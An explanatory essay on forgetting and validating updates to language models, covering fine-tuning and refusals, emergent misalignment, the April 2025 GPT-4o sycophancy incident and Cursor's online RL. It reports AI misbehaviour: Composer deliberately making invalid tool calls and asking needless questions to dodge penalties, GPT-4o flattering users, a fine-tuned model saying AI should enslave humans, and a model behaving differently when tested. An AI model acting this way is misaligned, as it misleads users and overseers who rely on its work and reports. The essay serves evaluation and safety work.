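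Training on correct demonstrations can make a model forget earlier tasks because the model also learns the demonstrations' style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier in which supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also fits each task's preferred wording. Learning that wording can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. This could plausibly explain part of the gap in language models, but the analysis covers only a linear model that outputs a single token.

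### How much depends on the training settings

More recent work suggests that much of the forgetting in these comparisons came from the settings used for SFT. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated parts of the earlier experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches. In a tool-use test on a 7B model, these settings lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. In another test, SFT matched RL on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

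Their main comparison was with the method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026). In this method, the model writes an answer without seeing the demonstration, and a slowly updated copy of the model with the demonstration in its prompt acts as the teacher. The model thus learns from demonstrations while training on its own answers.

Joshi and colleagues chose the settings for each method based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in average score on earlier abilities. The table gives the results in percentage points.

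| New task | Method | Gain on new task | Loss of earlier ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Science | Self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Tool use | Self-distillation | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam | Self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Self-distillation and SFT were close on science and tool use, but self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam. It also worked over a wider range of learning rates. For SFT on science, choosing settings by the new task alone added 2.2 points to the gain but 7.1 points to the loss.

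A developer can find a good batch size and learning rate without trying every combination. Joshi and colleagues start with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate. If scores on earlier abilities fall by more than 2 points, they try lower rates. Otherwise, they try higher ones. This search needed four training runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for science and tool use, and came within 2.72 points of the best combined score on the bar exam.

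These results show that training on the model's own answers isn't necessary for good retention. They don't rule out an advantage for RL, because most of the comparisons were with self-distillation, and *RL's Razor* had already compared the best results from many settings. They are also consistent with distance from the original model predicting forgetting, since a lower learning rate would normally keep the model closer. Joshi and colleagues found that how far the weights had moved did not predict which runs would forget badly, but they do not report testing whether KL divergence did.

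Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) challenge the claim more directly in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. Their RL model kept more of its earlier ability than their SFT model, despite having a larger KL divergence from the original model. But this is a weak test of the claim because they measured the divergence on prompts for old tasks instead of the new one, tested only one 3B model, and started the RL run from the SFT model.

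Harmon and colleagues found no consistent difference between RL and SFT among released reasoning models. The models also differed in their data and starting points, which could hide a real effect. For most developers, it is practical to lower the learning rate and broaden the data first, then try training on the model's own answers if it still forgets too much.

### Fine-tuning and refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, using a small share of its training data. A company that later fine-tunes the model on customer questions or maths problems may include no requests that the model should refuse. Almost every example then makes a helpful answer more likely, and nothing in the data maintains the refusals. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the person doing it doesn't intend to.

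*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on school maths problems with many settings. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew, although larger models lost less. At a divergence of about 0.3 per token, helpfulness had nearly collapsed. Checking the content of the training data would not have revealed the problem, because the data had nothing to do with safety.

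The precautions that protect other abilities also help preserve a model's refusals of harmful requests. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, most of the forgetting affected tasks where the model writes free text, including refusing harmful requests, and lower learning rates generally reduced it. A developer can also replay examples of refusals, but should include answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, or the model may start refusing those too.

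### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues showed this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. In some, it argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

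The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes this work and reports that neither dataset produced the broad change. The teaching examples contained similar flaws, so insecure code alone can't explain the result. A plausible explanation is that the model learned a general tendency to harm the user, because that fits examples of an assistant hiding flaws in its work.

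The 20% figure applies to questions the researchers selected, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The effect also varied between models and was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32B Qwen coding model. Even so, the experiment shows that a developer can't judge an update only by the subject of its data, because a coding test would reveal the security flaws but not the change in answers about other subjects.

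### Do models revert to their pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2024) argues that post-training is often less durable than pretraining, even though it is more recent, and that further training tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour. The researchers call this elasticity. In their experiments, performance fell quickly under further training until the model was close to its pretrained behaviour, and then fell much more slowly.

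"Language Models Resist Alignment" treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model with a lower loss compresses text into fewer bits. The paper argues that when something disturbs the model, how well it compresses each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size.

A simplified calculation shows where this could come from. Suppose a model has the best possible fit to N₁ pretraining examples and N₂ post-training examples together. Its total loss is N₁L₁ + N₂L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are the average losses on the two datasets. At the minimum, a very small change in the weights leaves the total unchanged, so

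change in L₂ = −(N₁/N₂) × change in L₁

If pretraining has 1,000 times as many examples as post-training, a change that lowers the average pretraining loss by 0.001 raises the average post-training loss by 1. The loss on the smaller dataset is much more sensitive to the change.

However, this equation is symmetrical, so the opposite change would lower the post-training loss by 1 and raise the pretraining loss by only 0.001. The calculation therefore explains why post-training might be fragile, but not why a disturbance would push the model back towards pretraining, since the direction of the push depends on the new data.

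The starting point is also unrealistic because developers don't usually fit the pretraining and post-training data together. If a model learns a single number, with a target of 0 in pretraining and 1 in post-training, fitting both datasets together with 1,000 times as much pretraining data gives about 0.001. Training on the pretraining data first and the post-training data second gives a number near 1. Further training with a target of 0 then returns the model to its pretraining value, but a target of 5 moves it away from both earlier targets.

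Reversion may still be common in practice, because much fine-tuning data resembles ordinary text and contains few refusals. Ji and colleagues found that elasticity grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. That seems to conflict with the maths fine-tuning experiment, where larger models kept more of their safety. The difference may come from the data, since Ji and colleagues trained models to reverse earlier behaviour, while the maths problems were unrelated to it.

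Reversion also can't fully explain emergent misalignment. If any disturbance to the weights restored pretrained behaviour, training on insecure code written for teaching should have had a similar effect to training on code with hidden flaws. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested elasticity systematically across all of pretraining and post-training. Their evidence is a good reason to retest safety after every update, but it doesn't establish a general law.

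### Whether lost abilities are gone

Like the image classifiers that had forgotten an earlier task, a language model may fail a test while still holding much of the information needed to pass it. This matters for restoring lost abilities and also for safety, because a model that has stopped giving dangerous answers may still be able to produce them.

The simplest way to check whether a model still has the knowledge is to change the prompt. Harmon and colleagues did this for the code-trained models by adding worked examples. Where that restored the right answers, the knowledge was still in the weights. Some reasoning models also answered multiple-choice questions with a number when the test required a letter, so part of the measured drop in their scores came from a change in answer format.

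Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable while free-text scores fell. That suggests some knowledge survived, although the two kinds of test also covered different abilities. A better comparison would ask the same questions in both formats.

Quick recovery during retraining is further evidence that something useful remains after forgetting, though not necessarily the original information. The short recovery stage in the multi-teacher distillation study undid most of the forgetting, but it used saved checkpoints as teachers, so the model could have relearned some of the material from them.

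A developer can check whether a model still holds facts it seems to have forgotten by retraining it on some of them and testing it on the others. Suppose a model has forgotten 1,000 unrelated facts. If retraining on 100 of them restores most of the remaining 900, the model must still have held those facts, because the 100 examples could not have taught them. If only the 100 improve, the rest are probably lost or much harder to reach. Giving the same retraining to a second model that never learned the facts shows how much of the improvement comes from better guessing or a more suitable answer format.

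### Putting the best data last

Developers also use recency deliberately by saving more of their best data for the end of pretraining. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that adding training problems from two maths benchmarks while the learning rate fell to zero improved an 8B model's results on those benchmarks' validation problems by 24.0% and 6.4%. The gains for a 405B model were negligible, perhaps because it already did well on such problems.

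The falling learning rate limits how much the last data can change the model. In the single-number model, where gradient descent acts as a decay scheme, suppose training takes 10,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.001. The best data makes up 5% of the first 9,000 steps and 50% of the last 1,000, or 9.5% of all the examples. If the learning rates in the last 1,000 steps add up to S, those steps have a total weight of about 1 − e^(−S).

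| Learning rate | S | Weight of the last 1,000 steps | Weight of the best data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 1 | 63% | 33% |
| Constant, then falling steadily to zero over the last 1,000 steps | 0.5 | 39% | 23% |
| Falling steadily to zero over the whole run | 0.05 | 5% | 7% |

With the last schedule, the best data gets 7% of the weight if the developer saves it for the end, compared with 9.5% if the developer mixes it evenly through the run. By the time most of the saved data arrives, the learning rate is too low for it to have much effect. A developer who wants late data to count should keep the rate high until that data begins and then lower it. Lowering the rate still helps because a constant rate leaves the model more exposed to noise in the last few batches.

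The percentages will differ in a language model, where the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. In a direction with ten times the curvature, the last 1,000 steps would have 39% of the weight even under the third schedule. Short trial runs are therefore a better guide than the formula for choosing the final mixture.

Developers need to screen data near the end of training especially carefully, because a burst of bad examples there gets the same extra weight as good ones. A low final learning rate protects earlier training only until the next stage begins. If the developer raises the rate again for fine-tuning, the new examples can quickly outweigh the data that came last in pretraining.

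## Testing an update before release

A developer who trains each update on a copy of the model can test the copy before anyone uses it. The tests should show what the copy has learned and lost, and whether either change is larger than chance would produce.

### The accuracy table

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) tests a model on every task each time it finishes training on one, and puts the results in a table. The invented example below has three tasks, and an untrained model would score 10% on each.

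| After training on | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task 1 | 90% | 12% | 11% |
| Task 2 | 80% | 88% | 16% |
| Task 3 | 70% | 82% | 84% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (70 + 82 + 84)/3 = 78.7%. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, from just after the model learned each one to the last row. Here it is ((70 − 90) + (82 − 88))/2 = −13 points. Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps with a task the model has not yet trained on, which here is ((12 − 10) + (16 − 10))/2 = 4 points.

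Chaudhry and colleagues use intransigence to measure a model's failure to learn a new task. If a model trained on all the data together scores 90% on task 3 and the updated model scores 84%, intransigence on that task is 90 − 84 = 6 points.

Models with the same average accuracy can have different faults. Suppose another model scored 90% and 86% on the first two tasks just after learning them, and finished with 88%, 84% and 64% on the three tasks. Its average is also 78.7%, but its backward transfer is only −2 points and its intransigence is 26. The model in the table needs more replay, while this one is probably too strongly protected against change.

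Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's results on 20 tasks of rotated handwritten digits show the same problem. With one pass over each task's data, an ordinary network had a final average accuracy of 53% and backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes, the figures were 43% and −40 points. Accuracy just after learning a task, calculated from these figures, rose from about 61% to 81% with the extra training, but the network later lost much of that accuracy.

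Judging a single update takes only two rows of results, one for the model in use and one for the candidate, but these can miss what happens during the update.

### The drop just after a switch

Accuracy on old tasks often falls sharply when training switches to new data, and then recovers. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested models at every training step and named this the stability gap in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*. One of their models used replay while it learned 100 kinds of image in 20 groups. Its final accuracy averaged 32.9%, but its lowest accuracy on each earlier group after learning it averaged 0.5%. Worst-case accuracy, which combines these minimums with accuracy on the newest group, was 4.1%.

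The two-weight model shows why replay doesn't prevent the drop. Suppose its weights start at (1, 1), the old case makes up half of each batch, and the learning rate is 0.25.

| Training steps | Prediction for old case (target 2) | Prediction for new case (target 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 2.47 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.93 |

The old case has no error at the start, so its gradient is zero and only the new case changes the weights. Once those changes make the old prediction wrong, the old case's gradient starts to move the weights back. A developer who tested only before training and after 30 steps would see almost no change in the old prediction.

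Keeping more old data does not solve the stability gap. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, found the gap even when a network trained on all the old and new data together. Adjusting the gradients to avoid raising the loss on old tasks gave no clear and consistent benefit. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found a gap in all four reinforcement-learning algorithms they tested on simple balancing tasks, even with full access to past tasks. They then tested weights on a straight line between the models before and after each task switch. For two of the algorithms, those weights performed well on average, so the drop came from the path training took, and a better path existed. For the other two, performance also fell sharply along the line.

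The gap between final and minimum accuracy grows when the new data is less like the old. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three sets of digits, each rotated further than the last. When they increased the rotation between sets from 10 to 80 degrees, the final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

Language models show a similar drop. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a 3B model was trained further on 50 billion tokens of medical text. Its accuracy on medical questions fell over the first 5 billion tokens and then recovered, although its loss on medical text improved throughout. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model was gaining medical knowledge while temporarily losing some of its ability to follow instructions. A developer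 would have missed the drop by tracking only the loss, and might have rejected a good update after a short trial.

If users talk to a model while it trains, they experience the drop directly, and De Lange and colleagues warn that an attacker could trigger one by suddenly changing the data. If users receive only finished copies, the main danger is that training stops at the low point. Testing most often just after a switch to new data therefore makes sense. Pusch and colleagues tested every 15 steps at first and every 250 later. The developer can also phase in the new data. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a much smaller drop when the weight of new examples rises gradually from zero.

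### Recent and old test data

A model that follows a burst scores higher on a held-out set drawn only from recent data. Suppose 40% of the questions in such a set come from a burst, and the current model correctly answers 80% of the ordinary questions and 20% of the burst questions, for a score of 56%. An update that raises accuracy to 95% on burst questions but lowers it to 70% on ordinary ones scores 80%. The score rises 24 points, but most users would get a worse model once the burst ended.

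In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023), Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues found this problem in a standard test that uses photos of 10,788 landmarks in their original order. Photos of the same landmark often arrive together, so a program that ignored the image and repeated the last label was right 50% of the time. A classifier trained only on the newest photos scored 82% on the next photos, but 5% on a test covering the whole stream.

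They propose testing on slightly later data. They use the shortest delay at which repeating the last label does no better than chance. This delay was 256 photos for the landmarks and 16,384 for a larger collection. With the delay, the score of the classifier trained on the newest photos fell by about 70 points. The score of a classifier trained on a random sample of all the photos so far hardly changed, and was now clearly better. A developer can run the same check on any labeled stream. The delay doesn't help if the burst lasts longer than the delay, so the recent set also needs human-checked examples from other sources.

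A test set drawn only from old data has the opposite fault. If 10% of its answers are out of date, a model that gives the current answer to every question scores 90%, while one that has learned nothing since last year can score 100%. The developer should separate the questions whose answers have changed and update those answers. Li and colleagues did something similar with Wikipedia, comparing successive copies to make separate tests for changed and unchanged facts. They also found that a model's score on one month's facts could peak years after it trained on that month's web pages. A fact's date is therefore a poor guide to when a model will learn it, and a missing fact may need more examples instead of more recent ones.

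With these sets, the developer can tell several kinds of update apart.

| Recent data | Old answers that still hold | Answers that have changed | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better | Same | Better | Real adaptation |
| Better | Worse | Better | Real adaptation with some forgetting |
| Better | Worse | Same | The model is following a burst |
| Same | Same | Same | The model has learned too little |

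Each test set needs its own limit on how far the score may fall. If the developer averages the scores, a large gain on recent data can hide a loss that users would notice.

### Behaviour that must not change

A third held-out set should cover behaviour that ought to stay the same after every update, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. The wording of an answer may change, so the developer should score the kind of response, such as whether the model refused or complied.

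*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends first comparing two sets of answers from the same, unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, so a difference measured after an update is meaningful only if it is larger. Kaplan then fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Other traits hardly changed, so a single overall score would have missed these shifts.

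One of the models could reason before answering. When it did, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of its training data was harmful. Its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew if reasoning was turned off. Developers should therefore test both settings if users or operators can switch between them. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause them.

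Detecting rare failures requires a large test. If a candidate model refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate would pass about 5% of the time. With a 1% failure rate, a popular assistant could give many dangerous answers.

### Whether a difference is more than chance

Suppose the current model and the candidate answer the same 1,000 questions. The candidate gets 30 wrong that the current model got right, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) terms "negative flips". It also gets 20 right that the current model got wrong, so accuracy has fallen by 1 percentage point. McNemar's test, which Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt for language models, uses only the questions where the models differ:

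z = (newly wrong − newly right) / √(newly wrong + newly right)

Here z is 10/√50, or about 1.4. If the update made no difference, each of the 50 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and at least 30 would go the wrong way about 10% of the time, so this result is too weak to support a conclusion. At the same rates, 5,000 questions would give 150 newly wrong and 100 newly right, making z 50/√250, or about 3.2. Chance would produce a result this bad only about once in 1,000 tests.

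A weak result does not show that the update is safe. With 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.4. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, a test of this size would miss a real one-point drop about 59% of the time. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drop is roughly

6.2 × share of answers that change / (size of drop)²

If an update changes 5% of answers, detecting a one-point drop takes 3,100 questions, and detecting a half-point drop takes 12,400. A developer can decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, and release the update only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies within that limit.

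If the developer ignored the fact that both scores come from the same questions and treated them as independent, with accuracy near 80%, z would be only about 1.3 even with 5,000 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question. Miller also warns about related questions, such as several about one passage. Accounting for them tripled the standard error on one reading test. If the 5,000 questions are really 1,000 questions in five wordings each, and the answers to all five always change together, z falls back to 1.4.

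An unchanged model can give different answers when it is tested again. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged 8B model on about 25,000 questions, and 1.3% of its scores flipped between right and wrong. Different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, so the number of flips alone is poor evidence of damage. The developer should test the old and updated models on the same hardware and serving software.

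Using many test sets also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent sets and a 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant drop by chance. Kübler and colleagues suggest running two tests. The first pools all the questions and works best if the damage is widespread. The second checks whether the largest drop is bigger than chance would produce across all the sets, which suits updates that damage only one subject. Small gaps are often unreliable even in published rankings. *evalci* (2026) reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in one comparison were not statistically significant.

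### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A bad update can pass its tests if none of them covers the behaviour that changed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

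A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company made such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them into one model. Training included reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whose relative weights determined which answers the model learned to prefer. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

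OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Even a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64.

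The offline tests before the release generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their results with those of other users, and the people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' doubts and released the update.

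| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable, and late that night changes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
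| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer account |

OpenAI called the decision to launch "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It would treat problems with behaviour, including deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when metrics looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

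OpenAI trained and tested the new version of ChatGPT as a batch update before releasing it. The model's weights did not change during conversations. The new mix of rewards changed which answers the model preferred. This was not forgetting in the strict sense, because OpenAI did not report that the model had lost the ability to disagree with users.

The case is still useful evidence about validation, because the A/B tests measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward had trained the model to produce answers that users liked. The change that caused the problem was therefore likely to do well in the tests, much as a model that follows a burst does well on a test set drawn from that burst. A developer needs at least one important test that doesn't depend on the signal used in training.

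In a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake was letting the automated and A/B test results override the testers' doubts. That seems right, although testers will also have doubts about many harmless updates. A practical response is to test for the problem they suspect. OpenAI's staff could have written a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan or states a false belief, then compared how often the old and new models agreed with the user. This would have taken a few days at most, and the update wasn't urgent.

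### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the developer first gives the new model to a small share of users, such as 1%, and increases the share only if the results are acceptable. The developer should choose those users at random and compare them with people using the old model over the same days. Comparing the new model this week with the old model last week could confuse the effect of the update with a change in what users ask.

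The first stage has to include enough conversations to show whether the update makes a serious failure more common, for example by doubling its rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000 conversations.

| Conversations with each model | Expected failures, old model | Expected failures, new model | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 200 | 5.8 |

Each stage also has to last long enough for problems to appear. The rollout of the GPT-4o update finished within about a day, but OpenAI needed about two more days to conclude that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. A three-day stage at 1% would have limited the first exposure to about 5 million of the 500 million weekly users.

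A staged release might not have caught the problem, because the A/B test was already a small release and its results looked good. A longer stage helps only if the developer measures the right things. For an assistant, that means having people read a sample of conversations, with users' permission, as well as counting ratings and usage.

### When to roll back

The developer should write down the conditions for a rollback before the release, when there is less pressure to defend the update.

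| What the developer finds | Response |
| --- | --- |
| A confirmed serious failure that the old model does not share | Roll back immediately and investigate afterwards |
| A loss beyond the agreed limit on any held-out set | Roll back |
| More complaints or failures than among users of the old model | Stop expanding, and roll back if the difference persists in more data |
| Several testers describing a problem that no test covers | Stop expanding until there is a test for it |
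| Missing or unreliable monitoring data | Stop expanding until monitoring works again |

The developer shouldn't wait for statistical significance before acting on a serious failure. An unnecessary rollback usually loses a few days of improvement, while leaving a dangerous model in place can harm people. But rolling back can also do harm if the old model has a serious fault. Rolling back a fraud detector, for example, may let through a new kind of fraud that the update had learned to catch. The developer could then keep the update for those cases and use the old model for the rest.

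A quick rollback requires the old weights, system prompt and software settings, and enough computing capacity to run the old model for everyone. OpenAI's rollback took about a day to keep the service stable, and the change to the system prompt reduced the harm in the meantime. Developers should practise the procedure before they need it. They should also set aside the ratings and conversations collected from the faulty version, because training on them could bring the problem back in the next update.

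## Supervising a model that updates continually

A developer can test every update carefully and still end up with a much worse model after many updates. If each test compares the new version only with the one it will replace, losses too small to block any single release can accumulate.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose a developer releases an update whenever its accuracy on old questions is no more than 0.5 percentage points below the previous version's. A model that starts at 90% could then get worse with every release.

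| Release | Accuracy | Change from previous version | Change from original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 89.5% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 89.0% | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 88.5% | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20 | 80.0% | −0.5 | −10.0 |

All 20 releases pass. The developer can stop the decline by also comparing each candidate with an anchor checkpoint, a fixed, well-tested version of the model. If candidates may score at most 1 point below the anchor, the third release fails.

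The worst case under this rule is a loss of 10 points after 20 releases. If gains and losses of 0.5 points are equally likely, they partly cancel, and the typical change is 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2 points. A steady decline usually has a persistent cause, such as too little replay or a sender who keeps supplying hostile data.

Comparing the model with the anchor also takes fewer questions, because the accumulated loss is easier to detect than the small loss from each update. If 20 updates together change 20% of the answers, detecting the resulting 10-point drop takes about 124 questions, compared with about 12,400 for a 0.5-point drop from a single update that changes 5% of the answers.

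The anchor will eventually go out of date, so the comparison should cover only answers and behaviour that ought to stay the same. The comparison can also miss a loss that follows an improvement, because a model that gains 4 points and then loses them is level with the anchor again. The developer can prevent this by making a clearly better version the new anchor after a full evaluation. But replacing the anchor after every release would amount to comparing each version with the previous one.

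### Cursor's Tab model

Most developers release a new language model every few months. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has updated one of its models several times a day. The figures for its models come from Cursor itself.

The Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trains it on users' responses. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

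0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor's training method needs responses to the current model, because responses to an earlier version do not show how the current one performs. Cursor therefore releases a checkpoint, collects responses, updates the weights and starts again. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting responses to it takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

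The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions. For example, if users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, rejections would have fallen by about 30%.

Because each round lasts only two hours, a burst lasting one afternoon could affect two or three updates in a row. High traffic gives some protection, because supplying 1% of a round's requests would mean sending more than 300,000. A company with less traffic would need to rely more on source caps.

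### Composer and the faults in its reward

Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, reads files, runs commands and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each update has four steps.

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and convert the users' responses into rewards.
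2. Use the rewards to update all the model's weights.
3. Run the new version on a set of regression tests, including the company's own CursorBench.
4. Release it if the tests show no significant loss.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error for these results, and it has since released a newer model, Composer 2.5. The first two measures may also overlap with the training rewards, as in the GPT-4o case, because the measures and the rewards both come from users' responses.

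Small losses matter more at this pace. A new version every five hours would mean about 1,750 versions a year, so a loss of 0.01 points per version would add up to 17.5 points. Detecting a drop of 0.01 points from one version to the next would take about 6.2 million questions, even if the update changed only 1% of the answers. But after a month, the model would be about 1.4 points below its anchor, which a test of a few thousand questions could probably detect.

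Cursor found two faults in its reward that let its model, Composer, avoid penalties without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so training did not discourage them. Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

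In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling steeply, and changed the reward.

Comparing each release only with the previous version could easily miss a gradual change. If the editing rate fell by 1% with each release, it would be down by about 29% after a week of updates every five hours. Tracking a few basic rates over time, such as how often the model edits, asks a question or makes an invalid call, takes little computation and doesn't require predicting which fault will appear next.

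Jackson and colleagues argue that reward exploitation is more likely to be caught when a model is trained on real users than in a simulation, because users who are trying to get work done will notice it. This is plausible for code that fails to run, but less convincing for faults that users like or cannot see, such as flattery or a hidden security flaw. The argument also requires the reward to capture what users want, and in both of Cursor's cases it did not.

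### How an evaluation goes out of date

Cursor's updates still produce separate checkpoints, which the company tests before release. A system whose weights changed during each conversation would have no such checkpoint to test. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use.

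The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that a safety institute now tests a fixed model, so its report remains valid until the developer releases another version. If the model learns in use, the report becomes less accurate as the model changes.

The essay gives three examples of how an imagined coding assistant could change. It could learn more about attacking software from legitimate conversations with security researchers, and it could learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation resembles a test. The most worrying example is the gradual loss of refusals. Many users who object to a refusal have a good reason for their request, so a model that learns from user satisfaction could learn to give way when users object. Malicious users are just as satisfied as honest ones when they get an answer,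 so the model cannot use satisfaction to tell them apart.

Testing continuously would help, but the essay warns that the tests could enter the training data, and the model might learn to pass them without becoming safer. A developer can largely avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off and keeping the test conversations out of training. Outside evaluators who use the public version would need the developer's cooperation to do the same.

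Fast batch updates create a milder version of the problem. Each checkpoint is fixed, but a thorough expert evaluation may take three weeks, and a developer who updates the model every five hours could release about 100 versions in that time. Fully evaluating every version is impractical, so the developer has to decide which changes are large enough to need a full evaluation.

### Evaluating trajectories

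Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose studying how a system's behaviour develops over time as well as how it behaves at release. Their proposal covers systems that learn within one session, those that store information for later sessions, and those whose weights change. Copies of the same release can develop differently for each user, so testing every copy after every change is infeasible.

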